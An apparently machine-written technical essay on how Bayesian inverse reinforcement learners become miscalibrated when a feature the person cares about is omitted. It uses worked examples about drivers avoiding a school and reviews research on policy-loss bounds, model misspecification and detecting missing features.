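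Suppose half the drivers in a town have the reward f − 2g and avoid the school, while the other half have f + 2g and seek it out. Both kinds take fast routes equally often, so the learner reaches nearly the same posterior for everyone. For each driver, it gives a probability above 99.99% that the fast road past the school is better, but that is true for only half of them. Its forecasts of fast and slow trips are still right for every driver, and the average log loss matches the entropy of the forecast, as it always does for the maximum-entropy distribution. Forecast calibration is still well defined when a feature is missing, but a learner with calibrated forecasts can recommend the wrong road to half the drivers.

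Honesty about human values requires policy calibration, because people who rely on a machine mostly need to know how likely its plan is to be good for them. The interval for a reward weight matters to them only insofar as it affects that probability.

Calibration over the whole population is not enough. A learner that gave every driver in the town a probability of 50% would be calibrated in this sense, but its probabilities would not help distinguish one driver from another. The probabilities should also be calibrated within groups that the learner can tell apart, such as drivers with children at the school, if the learner has that information.

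### People without a fixed reward function

People may have no fixed reward function. Someone's preference between two routes may form only when a passenger asks about it, or change with the weather and the day's appointments. This is a serious objection to the first two kinds of calibration, because they are defined by whether a set contains the true θ. Policy calibration requires only that there is a fact about whether one policy is better than another for this person, in each comparison to which the machine assigns a probability.

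*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) treats weather forecasts in a similar way. A forecast of 30% need not estimate a "true" probability of rain, which may not exist, because we can compare the forecasts with whether it rained. The weights of a reward function could play the same part as the probability of rain. We would use them to produce statements about policies, and judge those statements rather than the weights.

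But it is easier to observe whether it rained than whether an outcome was good for a person. We might use the driver's judgment after a month on each route, although it could depend on when and how someone asks. If a person has no settled view even after reflection, a probability for that comparison is neither right nor wrong, and a machine should be able to leave it out. The objection therefore reduces the number of comparisons to which policy calibration applies, but it doesn't rule out all of them unless one believes that nothing is ever better or worse for anyone.

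Analysts must also choose what to count as value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) reanalysed 731 episodes of acute illness among employed American men in 1987, who chose each day whether to work and whether to see a physician. The study estimated how the men's value would change if they could not see a physician during the first three days and chose again among the remaining options. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated value rose by 0.383 (95% interval 0.310 to 0.455).

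Taking away an option should not benefit someone who chooses well. The estimate is positive because this measure of value counts only the systematic part of the reward and omits the daily shocks, which in Rust's model are real reasons for wanting to see a physician. An interval for this estimate could have perfect coverage for its target and still mislead anyone who used it to decide whether the men would be better off.

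### Why a Bayesian learner expects to be calibrated

A learner with the wrong set of reward functions still assigns probability zero to its forecasts being miscalibrated in the long run. This follows from a theorem Dawid proved about a forecaster with a single probability distribution over everything that could be observed. Each day, the forecaster uses this distribution, conditional on the past, to give a probability for an event on the next day. Someone picks a test set of days, using any rule that decides whether to include each day before its outcome is known. Let p be the proportion of test days on which the event occurs and π the average probability that the forecaster gave for those days. If the test set grows without limit, the forecaster's own distribution assigns probability one to p − π tending to zero.

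The proof uses the fact that, given the past, the forecaster expects each error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast) to average zero. The errors are therefore uncorrelated and cannot keep building up in one direction. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so by the forecaster's own probabilities, the average error over a fixed set of 10,000 days has a standard deviation of at most 0.005.

An odd consequence of the result is that a forecaster who corrects for a poor record is no longer following the original distribution. Suppose the forecaster names a median temperature each day, and 80 of the first 100 days turn out warmer than the median. Under the forecaster's own distribution, the chance of at least 80 such days is less than one in a billion. But the same distribution still gives the next day an even chance of being warmer than its median, by definition, and the forecaster has already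 used the past 100 days to choose that median.

The same is true of a reward learner that follows Bayes' rule. It may give any reward function in its set a high or low probability, but it always gives zero probability to its forecasts being systematically wrong in the long run, even after they have gone wrong. So no number in the posterior can serve as a warning that the model has failed.

Dawid found this troubling, because it makes a coherent forecaster give probability zero to something any sensible person regards as possible. Dawid left open whether some distribution could correct itself and stay coherent, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Joseph Kadane was less worried. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, he replied that coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with one another, and that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the limit. That seems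 right as a defence of coherence, but it does little to reassure someone relying on the forecasts.

Dawid saw no paradox for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users never thought it infallible and they modify or discard it when its predictions fail. Reward learners are also constructed systems, so their users can do the same, but they need a check outside the posterior to detect the failure.

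The result of such a check depends on the test set. Suppose a driver can take a fast route past a school or a slow route around it, and prefers to avoid the school only in term time. The driver takes the fast route on 65% of trips during term and 97% in the holidays, which make up a quarter of the year. A learner that assumes a constant preference settles on a forecast of 73%, which matches the share of all trips that are fast. But only about 66% of trips that follow a slow one are fast, because slow trips cluster in term time. Dawid makes the same point with a forecaster who assumes that rainy days are independent when wet weather tends to persist.

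Dawid's theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns how each event turned out. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without such feedback, a coherent assessor expects to be calibrated only under a further condition. A learner observes the driver's route every day but receives feedback on whether the route was good for the driver only if someone asks, so policy calibration is the hardest of the four kinds to check.

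### Tests with simulated demonstrators

Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so researchers test coverage on simulated reward functions. In simulation-based calibration, they draw a parameter from the prior, use it to generate data from the model, compute the posterior, and record the true value's rank among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, the ranks should be spread evenly. *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026) describes the typical failures: a U-shaped histogram of ranks means the posterior is too narrow, a mound means it is too wide, and a lean to one side means it is in the wrong place.

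An exact posterior must pass the test, so a failure shows that the program has approximated the posterior badly. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) uses the test to detect such errors. A pass is not evidence that real people resemble the simulated ones.

Few studies apply such tests to reward posteriors. The gridworld comparison by Bajgar and colleagues seems to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that directly checks the coverage of reward intervals. Coverage was about right for ValueWalk and QVIRL, but AVRIL's intervals contained the true value only about half the time. The study also checked 90% intervals for the probabilities of the expert's actions, which contained the true value 91.0% of the time for ValueWalk, 91.3% for QVIRL and 72.7% for AVRIL. AVRIL was thus less overconfident about the expert's behaviour than about the rewards.

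Good coverage for each state's reward does not guarantee good coverage for a policy's value, which sums rewards over many states. On the two-route menu with both features recorded, the weights on f and g each had a 95% interval from −1.89 to 0.89, but the demonstrations determined that their sum was exactly −1. That sum is the reward of the fast road past the school. A program that reported the same two intervals but treated the weights as independent would give that road an interval from −2.96 to 0.96.

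Bajgar and colleagues compared expected and actual returns on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible under the true reward. The policy that was optimal for ValueWalk's average reward function scored 75.4, whereas the posterior's expectation was 112.1. The gap may reflect overconfidence, but it does not settle whether the posterior was calibrated about policies, because even a perfectly calibrated posterior would show a gap in this direction. The scale depends on each gridworld's true reward, and where that reward happens to offer little to gain, dividing by the small range inflates the posterior's expectation.

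Van der Laan and colleagues tested fixed-reward coverage for policy values, with confidence intervals that use no prior. In the original environment, every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between two policies, and their method relies on this. In 300 repetitions with 10,000 observed transitions each, 95% intervals contained the true value 97.0% of the time for a fixed policy and 94.3% of the time for the policy the person would choose after losing an option. With 2,500 transitions, the figures were 93.7% and 90.0%.

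These intervals include a correction for bias. Without it, the bias for the fixed policy rose from 0.046 to 0.082 as the number of transitions grew from 2,500 to 10,000, while the standard deviation fell from 0.111 to 0.048. If the errors are roughly normal, intervals of the same nominal level around the uncorrected estimate would contain the truth about 93% of the time with 2,500 transitions and only about 60% with 10,000.

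### Bounds on policy loss

The work closest to a test of policy calibration began with Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted an upper limit on how much a person loses when a machine follows a given policy instead of the best one. Their program samples reward functions from the posterior and computes the loss under each:

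Zᵢ = (value of the best policy for Rᵢ) − (value of the machine's policy under Rᵢ).

It then sorts the losses and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, moved up slightly because the number of samples is finite.

Brown and Niekum tried this on 200 random 9-by-9 gridworlds with eight features, each with randomly drawn true weights and optimal demonstrations. For policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the 95th-percentile bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases, and the 99th-percentile bound was in all cases. On average, the 95th-percentile bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An older theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire was still 47.5 after nine demonstrations. No policy could lose more than 20 under the study's limits on rewards and its discount factor, so the older bound was always correct but uninformative.

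The accuracy of the bounds depended on how rational the learner assumed the demonstrator to be. When the simulated demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, rationality coefficients above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. With a coefficient of 50, the learner modeled the random actions as deliberate, and the bounds often fell below the true loss. The learner's set of possible reward functions always included the true one, so policy calibration can fail even when no feature is missing.

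*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) later turned the bound into a rule for when to stop asking for demonstrations. A robot stops once a high percentile of its posterior loss falls below a threshold, which the user sets as a percentage of the difference between the best policy and a random one. In 5-by-5 gridworlds with four features, the bounds were correct in almost all cases and close to zero after five or six demonstrations. The paper also reports that robots using the rule reached the performance levels that people in a user study wanted.

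Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related guarantee for a learner that chooses where to request demonstrations. The learner stops once the probability, under its own posterior, that its policy is within ε of the best is at least 1 − δ, and the proof bounds the expected number of requests. In one set of 16 random gridworlds, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, the policy met this target within 50 requests, and its true loss was then zero. The simulation drew the true rewards from the learner's prior.

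In all the gridworld tests of policy-loss bounds, the learner could express the simulated person's reward function. The tests show that the bounds can work when the feature list is complete, but not how often a bound would hold for a driver who cares about a school that the learner does not record.

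## What an omitted feature does to the posterior

Snow is on the learner's list of features, but summer trips carry no information about it, so even a million of them leave the snow weight as uncertain as it was at the start. The school is not on the list, so the posterior has no weight for it and cannot represent uncertainty about it. The posterior over the listed weights still narrows with every trip, by the same formula as if the list were complete. The available routes determine which values it narrows to and whether its width around them is correct.

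### Where the posterior settles

Let P_E be the person's actual distribution over paths and P_θ the distribution that the model predicts for weights θ. Each demonstration adds a term log P_θ(τ) to the log likelihood of θ, and the average of these terms over the person's paths is

E[log P_θ(τ)] = −H(P_E) − D(P_E‖P_θ).

The entropy H(P_E) is the same for every θ, so only the relative entropy D(P_E‖P_θ) distinguishes the candidates. If one set of weights has a relative entropy 0.1 nats lower than another, each trip multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(0.1) on average. The prior multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which enough trips outweigh. The posterior therefore concentrates around the best-fitting weights, θ*, whose predicted behaviour is closest in relative entropy to the person's own. These weights exist even if no weights are right. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that posteriors behave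 this way when the model is wrong.

For the path formula, θ* is the set of weights that a maximum-entropy fit would find with unlimited data, because the relative entropy is lowest where the predicted feature averages equal the person's true ones. The posterior therefore concentrates around these weights.

Bochkina credits Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) with the first theorem about the shape of the posterior around θ*. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, proved a version with weaker conditions. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution. For the path formula, its centre and covariance are

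centre: θ* + V⁻¹(μ̂ − μ_E), covariance: V⁻¹/n.

Here μ̂ is the vector of observed feature averages, μ_E is the vector of true averages, and V is the covariance matrix of the features under the model at θ*. A learner with a perfect model would compute the posterior's width from the same expression. The expression does not include the relative entropy that remains at θ*, so a model that fits the person badly can produce a posterior as narrow as that of a model that fits exactly.

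The theorem requires a single best-fitting θ*, a prior that gives it positive density, and a V with no flat directions. The last condition fails for the snow weight in summer. Bochkina also describes simulations in which the posterior concentrated around a mixture of the model's distributions instead of the best single one. This cannot happen with the path formula and a fixed list of features, because the log likelihood has one peak and the observed averages determine its location. It might happen with more elaborate reward models.

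### The wrong sign on the two-route menu

On the two-route menu, the fast road passes the school and has a true reward of −1, against 0 for the slow road. The driver therefore takes the fast road on exp(−1)/(1 + exp(−1)), or 26.9%, of trips. The learner can attribute this only to speed, so its best-fitting weight on speed is −1, although the driver's actual weight is +1. The posterior narrows around −1 as data accumulate, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.07 after 1,000.

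Each trip multiplies the odds of −1 against +1 by about 1.59 on average. After 100 trips, the odds against the driver's actual weight are typically around 10²⁰ to 1. A designer who knows that drivers like speed could use a prior that reflects this, but that would only delay the result. Under a normal prior with mean +1 and standard deviation 0.2, the posterior peaks at about 0.04 after 100 trips and at −0.78 after 1,000.

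A learner that included both features would instead keep its wide 95% interval for the speed weight, from −1.89 to 0.89, however many trips it was given. Omitting the school feature makes the speed weight look well determined, even though the evidence is the same.

The figure of −1 is the correct difference in reward between the driver's two original roads, but it is misleading when applied to other roads. If a fast road that avoids the school opened, its reward for the driver would be 1 higher than the slow road's, but the learner would estimate it as 1 lower. After 100 trips, the learner's posterior probability that the new road is better would be less than one in 100,000.

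How far the speed weight moves depends on how the omitted feature is distributed over the available routes. When the listed feature takes only the values 0 and 1, there is an exact formula. If θ is the true weight on speed and w the weight on the omitted feature g, then

θ* = θ + log(average of exp(wg) over fast routes) − log(average of exp(wg) over slow routes).

On the two-route menu the first average is exp(−2) and the second is 1, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. On the four-route menu the two averages are equal and cancel. Removing the slow road past the school from that menu leaves three routes, and the best-fitting weight becomes 0.43. The same driver would thus appear to dislike speed in one town, to like it mildly in another and to like it a good deal in a third. (Comparing towns is one way to notice that something is missing.)

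### The right weight and no school

On the four-route menu, the learner's posterior for the speed weight concentrates around the true value, +1, with the same standard deviations as before. Its 95% intervals contain +1 in about 95% of repeated sets of trips, so the learner has good fixed-reward coverage for the one weight it estimates.

The learner nevertheless assigns the fast road past the school a reward 1 higher than that of the slow road that avoids it, when its true reward is 1 lower. A wider interval for θ would do little to correct this error. If the interval included negative values, the learner would become unsure whether fast roads are better than slow ones, but it would still be certain that the two fast roads are equally good, when their rewards to the driver differ by 2. The posterior has no spread in this difference because θf is the same for both roads at every θ.

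The harm grows when a machine can choose from options that the driver never had. Suppose a new express road is twice as fast as the others, so that f = 2, and passes three schools. The learner expects a reward of 2, but the driver would get 2 − 6 = −4. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, under certain assumptions, a policy that optimises a reward function with some relevant features missing can be arbitrarily bad under the full reward function.

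### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

On both menus, the posterior had the right width for the value it concentrated around, because the feature was always 0 or 1. A model that matches the average of such a feature also matches its variance. If a feature has more than two values, the model can match the average but get the variance wrong, and then the posterior's width is also wrong.

The formula for the centre shows why. From one set of demonstrations to another, the centre moves around θ* by V⁻¹(μ̂ − μ_E), so its covariance is

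V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n,

where J is the actual covariance matrix of the feature totals over the person's independent trips. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. The posterior reports V⁻¹/n instead. The two agree when J = V, as they do if the model is right. When it is wrong, as Koers and colleagues point out, the posterior variance can be larger or smaller than the sandwich variance, or equal to it, so the intervals can err in either direction. Bochkina adds that no unbiased estimator of θ* can have a lower variance than the sandwich when the true model is unknown. A better way of fitting the weights would therefore not close the gap.

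For example, suppose a driver has three routes with speeds 0, 1 and 2 and is indifferent to speed. The middle route has a property that the learner does not record, such as a view of the sea or a dangerous bend. By symmetry, the driver's average speed is 1 however he feels about that property, so the best-fitting speed weight θ is 0, which is correct. With this weight, the model gives the three routes equal probability, so its variance in speed is 2/3. The actual variance in the driver's speed depends on how often he takes the middle route.

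| Weight on the omitted feature | Trips by the middle route | Posterior standard deviation, 1,000 trips | Actual standard deviation of the fitted weight | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6.3% | 0.039 | 0.046 | 90% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 0.039 | 0.039 | 95% |
| +2 | 78.7% | 0.039 | 0.022 | 99.9% |

When a driver avoids the middle route and takes the extreme ones, the average speed varies more from sample to sample than the learner predicts, so the learner's posterior intervals are too narrow. When a driver seeks out the middle route, the average speed varies less than predicted, and the intervals are too wide. Omitting a feature can therefore make the learner either overconfident or underconfident about the weights of the features it includes, and in both cases the posterior is wrong about the middle route.

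On this menu the overconfidence is mild. Even if the driver never took the middle route, coverage would be 89%. The overconfidence gets worse when the model predicts that most trips will take a middle route. With ten middle routes instead of one, all with an omitted weight of −2, coverage falls to 70%.

Omitted features that persist from one trip to the next can make the posterior's width wrong even for a feature that is 0 or 1. Suppose that in half of all weeks, chosen at random, the driver has a child in the car. He takes the fast road on 50% of trips in those weeks and on 90% in the others. The learner does not record the child and treats every trip as an independent draw with a 70% chance of being fast. With ten trips a week, its 95% intervals contain the best-fitting weight only 77% of the time, because ten trips in the same week provide less information than ten trips from different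 weeks. This seems to me the more likely source of overconfidence in practice, since moods, passengers and seasons all last longer than one trip.

Koers and colleagues came to the subject from astronomy, where researchers replace complicated models of the early universe with simpler Gaussian ones. Some published error bars for the universe's expansion rate do not overlap, possibly because the simpler models make them the wrong width.

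### Matching features without matching value

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee avoids inference about the weights altogether, by asking only that the machine's feature expectations match the person's. With an omitted feature, the difference in value between the two policies becomes

θ·(μ − μ_E) + w(ν − ν_E),

where ν and ν_E are the averages of the omitted feature under the machine's policy and the person's. Matching the listed features removes the first term and places no limit on the second beyond what the environment imposes.

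The driver on the four-route menu gets an average reward of 0.493 per trip. Any policy that goes fast on 73.1% of trips matches the driver's features, but the values of these policies range from −1.269 if they always pass the school to 0.731 if they never do. The maximum-entropy forecast, used as a policy, passes the school on half of its trips and has a value of −0.269, which is 0.762 less per trip than the driver gets.

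On the two-route menu, by contrast, the guarantee holds even though the learner has no feature for the school. The only fast road is also the only one that passes the school, so a policy that goes fast as often as the driver must also pass the school as often. Imitation is therefore safe on this menu even though the learner gets the sign of the speed weight wrong, and it fails on the menu where the learner gets that weight right.

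*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) bounds the loss using a quantity called the teaching risk. Let φ(s) now list every feature that matters to the person, and let the true reward be w*·φ(s), with w* scaled to length one. The learner observes only Aφ(s), where the matrix A drops or combines some features. The teaching risk ρ is the largest value of w*·v over the directions v that the learner can't observe, meaning those with Av = 0, of length at most one. It ranges from 0, when the learner can observe everything the person cares about, to 1, when it can observe none of it.

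If the learner matches the visible feature averages to within ε, the difference in value is at most

ε/σ + ρ × diameter,

where σ is the smallest factor by which A rescales a direction perpendicular to the invisible ones, and the diameter is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. To prove this, split the difference in feature expectations into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part has a length of at most ε/σ. The invisible part can be as long as the diameter, but the person's reward changes along it by at most ρ per unit of length.

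For the driver, the weights 1 and −2 give a teaching risk of 2/√5, or 0.89. In the original units of reward, the bound on the loss from a perfect match is 2.83 on the four-route menu. The forecast loses 0.762 there, and the worst matching policy loses 1.762. The bound is also 2.83 on the two-route menu, where the loss is zero, because it does not account for roads that link the two features.

The teaching risk also indicates how hard it is to make the best policy look best to the learner. In the three-speed example, a driver who gets +2 from the middle route prefers it, but no weight on speed makes a speed of 1 better than both 0 and 2. The learner cannot compute the teaching risk, because it depends on the true reward. In the paper, a teacher who knows the reward computes it and uses it to choose which features to teach the learner next.

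### Errors in the model of the person

Most research on wrong models in inverse reinforcement learning studies a related problem, in which the learner's set of candidate rewards includes the true reward function but the learner is wrong about how the person turns rewards into behaviour. The results seem to conflict at first, and their implications for omitted features are not obvious.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes leave the learner with the right optimal policies. With the action-by-action model of Ramachandran and Amir, the learner still gets the right policies from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator is not robust to any error. The standard models are also not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities,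 although Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would have a small effect.

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this is not guaranteed. They measured errors with the 0-to-1 distance between reward functions. If the learner assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the person's, then for some reward functions its answer is at a distance of 0.5 from the truth, or arbitrarily close to that. The same holds for the transition probabilities. The proofs use the same freedom as the motorway example.

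They also proved that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. On the two-route menu, a driver with a speed weight of 0.01 goes fast on 50.25% of trips, and one with a weight of −0.01 on 49.75%. Their behaviour is almost the same, but they rank the policies in opposite orders, so the distance between their reward functions is 1. Choosing the wrong policy for such a driver loses only 0.01 in reward if the driver really is nearly indifferent, but more if the driver cares strongly and chooses carelessly. The learner cannot tell from the trips which is the case.

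In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that a small error in the learner's model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward weights. For any set of recorded actions in an environment with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the learner's model, in every state and for every reward function, but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones. In their example, a person with one particular kind of reward is a billion times more drawn to actions in a tiny interval around the recorded one. They consider such people unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly where the data happen to be.

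Their main result is hopeful. It assumes that the log probability of every action, as a function of the weights, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Then the expected squared error in the weights is at most

(2/c) × the average relative entropy between the person's choices and the model's.

A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper limit on the error. Hong and colleagues motivate the assumption with the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and would not switch to vanilla if chocolate became more rewarding. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

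The assumption about curvature explains much of the disagreement. Along the directions of potential shaping, c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues assume there are no such directions, while Skalse and Abate use them to build their examples. The two groups also measure error differently. The weights 0.01 and −0.01 have a squared distance of 0.0004, which Hong and colleagues would count as negligible. Skalse and Abate object that squared distance can be tiny for reward functions with opposite rankings, and that a unique best-fitting reward function rarely exists in practice. I find the objection about uniqueness the stronger of the two for unrestricted reward functions, but it is much weaker when the designer has chosen a short list of features and the demonstrations vary all of them.

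The experiments by Hong and colleagues support the hopeful view under the conditions they tested. In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer the reward of a goal from simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or who cared too little about the future. Hong and colleagues also simulated biased pilots in a game about landing a spacecraft, then recorded ten real people playing it. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. As the learner's model moved from a near-optimal pilot towards a policy trained to imitate these players, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank steadily. In every test, the learner had only one unknown number to infer, and the true reward function was among those it considered.

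We can force an omitted feature into this framework by treating the driver's avoidance of the school as a quirk of behaviour and speed as the whole reward. On the two-route menu, the relative entropy between the driver's choices and those the model predicts for a speed weight of +1 is 0.462 nats. If the weights are limited to the range from −1 to 1, c is 0.045 and the bound on the squared error is about 20. The actual squared error is 4, the largest the range allows, so the bound is correct but adds nothing to the limit already set by the range. If the school's weight is −0.2 instead of −2, the learner infers 0.8 for speed, giving a squared error of 0.04 against a bound of 0.047. A minor omission therefore causes only a small error in the listed weights.

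On the four-route menu, the same translation gives an error of zero, because the speed weight is exactly right and leaving the school out of the reward is no longer a mistake once the school counts as a quirk. Skalse and Abate's framework is similarly limited, because it assumes that the true reward function lies in the learner's set and that the learner never sees behaviour its model rules out. Here the learner does see such behaviour, since no speed weight makes a driver use one fast road seven times as often as the other.

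Skalse and Abate suggest that a smaller set of reward functions could remove some of their worst cases, provided the set still contains the true reward function. A designer who removes a feature makes the remaining weights easier to determine, but also makes it more likely that the person cares about something the learner cannot represent.

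## Detecting that a feature is missing

The posterior does not show that a feature is missing, so detecting the omission requires comparing the model's predictions with the person's behaviour. This works only if the omitted feature changes behaviour in a way that no weights on the listed features can reproduce. On the four-route menu, the driver avoids the school on 88% of trips, while the best-fitting model without the school predicts 50%, a gap of 0.33 nats per trip. After 40 trips, the observed choices are typically about 500,000 times as probable under a model that includes the school with the right weight as under the model without it.

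On the two-route menu, the gap is zero. The driver takes the fast road on 26.9% of trips, and a model with a weight of −1 on speed predicts exactly that rate. Any given record of trips is therefore as probable for this driver as for one who dislikes speed and has no opinion about the school. Any test the designer applies to the record will raise an alarm equally often for both drivers, however many trips they make.

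A second pair of roads would change this. Suppose that on half of all days the driver chooses between a fast and a slow road that both avoid the school, and takes the fast one 73.1% of the time. A weight of +1 fits those days perfectly and a weight of −1 fits the others, but no single weight fits both. The best single weight is zero, which predicts 50% for every road and leaves a gap of 0.11 nats per trip. To detect this gap, the learner needs data on which roads were available each day, but no data on schools.

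The record also has to be detailed enough to show that a feature is missing. If it contains only f, it looks exactly like the record of a driver who cares only about speed, so from here on we assume that it identifies the road.

### Checking the model against simulated records

Bayesian statisticians often compare a model with data using a posterior predictive check. The learner draws weights from its posterior, simulates as many trips as it has observed, and computes a summary statistic of the simulated trips. It repeats this many times and counts how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one.

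Whether the check detects a missing feature depends heavily on which summary of the data it uses. Suppose the driver makes 40 trips on the four-route menu, 29 of them fast. If the summary is the share of fast trips, the check passes, because the learner has already fitted its weight to that share. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* that using the same data for the fit and the check makes alarms too rare, and they list remedies such as holding some data back. Holding trips back would not help here, because the forecast of fast trips is correct.

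Now suppose the summary measures how unevenly the driver divides the fast trips between the two fast roads. A typical record has 4 trips past the school and 25 on the road that avoids it. Every value of θ makes the two roads equally probable, so only about one in 10,000 simulated records with 29 fast trips is at least this uneven. The designer can choose this summary without suspecting that the school matters, simply by asking whether the driver is indifferent between roads with identical features.

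### Inferring the rationality coefficient

Bobu and colleagues look for the warning in the rationality coefficient β, which most methods fix in advance. Their robot infers β together with the weights. Written with rewards (they use costs, which reverses the sign), the probability of a path is

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(βθ·F(τ)) / Σ exp(βθ·F(τ′)),

where the sum runs over all paths τ′. The robot starts with a joint prior over θ and β and applies Bayes' rule to both.

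This works only if θ has a fixed length, because choices depend only on the product βθ and the size of β would otherwise mean nothing. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict θ to length one. Its direction then gives the relative importance of the features, and β measures how consistently the person acts on them.

The robot raises an alarm if, for every θ, the most probable value of β is below a threshold. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting this threshold with a few simulated demonstrations. The robot can then ask the person for clarification, discard the input, or keep planning with its posterior. When β is near zero, the posterior over θ stays close to the prior instead of concentrating around a wrong value.

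To test the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for the efficiency of the motion and the distances to the table and the laptop. The researchers used 19 possible directions for θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and they approximated the sum over paths with 1,500 sampled trajectories.

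When participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. For all 12 together, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration. Next, the participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature. As the method is designed to ensure, the posterior then spread almost evenly over the weights, with most of its probability on the lowest values of β.

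The participants then moved to a different position beside the arm and repeated the task with the same instruction about the body. Some of the paths that stayed away from the body now also stayed away from the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. It could no more detect this error than the learner on the two-route menu could. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and the robot had low confidence in what it inferred from their demonstrations. With all 12 combined, its confidence was fairly low, although protecting the laptop remained the leading explanation.

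Confidence could also be low when no feature was missing. Most people who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually. The robot's feature summed the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path under this feature drops to the table at once and stays there. A single natural demonstration therefore produced no clear peak, but all 12 demonstrations together identified the right weights with reasonably high β.

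### Corrections during a task

A person who pushes the arm while it is working gives the robot less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to respond almost immediately. Bobu and colleagues estimate β in this case from the effort behind the push. They compute the gentlest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push u, and set

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

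where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table, so β̂ is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may also change its distance from the table, but inefficiently, so β̂ is low. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and scales down its change to the weights accordingly.

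Bobu and colleagues obtained the conversion from single corrections made by 12 more people. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). In the main study, another 12 people corrected a robot that held a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each person tried both the new method and a standard one with fixed β, on tasks where the robot had the relevant feature and on tasks where it did not.

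When the feature was missing, the new method had lower regret (p = 0.001), meaning the features of the robot's path were closer to those of the desired path. When the robot had the feature, the methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their answers about whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning something false but still does not learn the missing feature.

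The conversion depends on labelled examples. The researchers told people what to correct and so knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. Designers can produce more examples by deleting features they know about. It is harder to test whether people push in a similar way when they care about something no designer has thought of.

### What a low β measures

Because θ has length one, β is the length the weights would have without this restriction. It measures how strongly the listed features guide the person's choices, not how well the model fits. On the four-route menu, the learner infers β = 1 for the driver who avoids the school and would infer the same value for a driver who cares only about speed, so no threshold on β can distinguish them.

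The reverse error is also possible. In the earlier example with three speeds, a driver who is indifferent to speed but loves the sea view on the middle road gets β = 0, as does a driver who picks roads at random. In the robot experiments, a low β was informative partly because the designer assumed that nobody guides a robot arm at random, which the demonstrations could not have shown.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They also warn that a richer set of reward functions makes detection harder, because almost any single demonstration will fit some function in the set. More varied demonstrations would help, for the same reason the second pair of roads does.

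### Noise, bias or a missing feature

Carelessness is fairly easy to distinguish from a missing feature if the learner can check individual roads. Random mistakes would split the fast trips evenly between the two fast roads, but the driver uses one seven times as often as the other.

A poor fit can also arise because the person is still learning, even if no feature is missing. Someone new to town might try every road for a month before settling on one. In simulations, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found evidence that treating a learning demonstrator's policy as fixed makes the inference worse. Modelling the person as a learner gave good results in most cases, even with the wrong learning parameters. Learning demonstrators were sometimes more informative than settled ones, because their early choices distinguished between rewards that lead to the same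 final behaviour. Checking whether the misfit fades over time can help identify learning as the cause. If the driver avoids the school road as much in the second year as in the first month, learning is an unlikely explanation.

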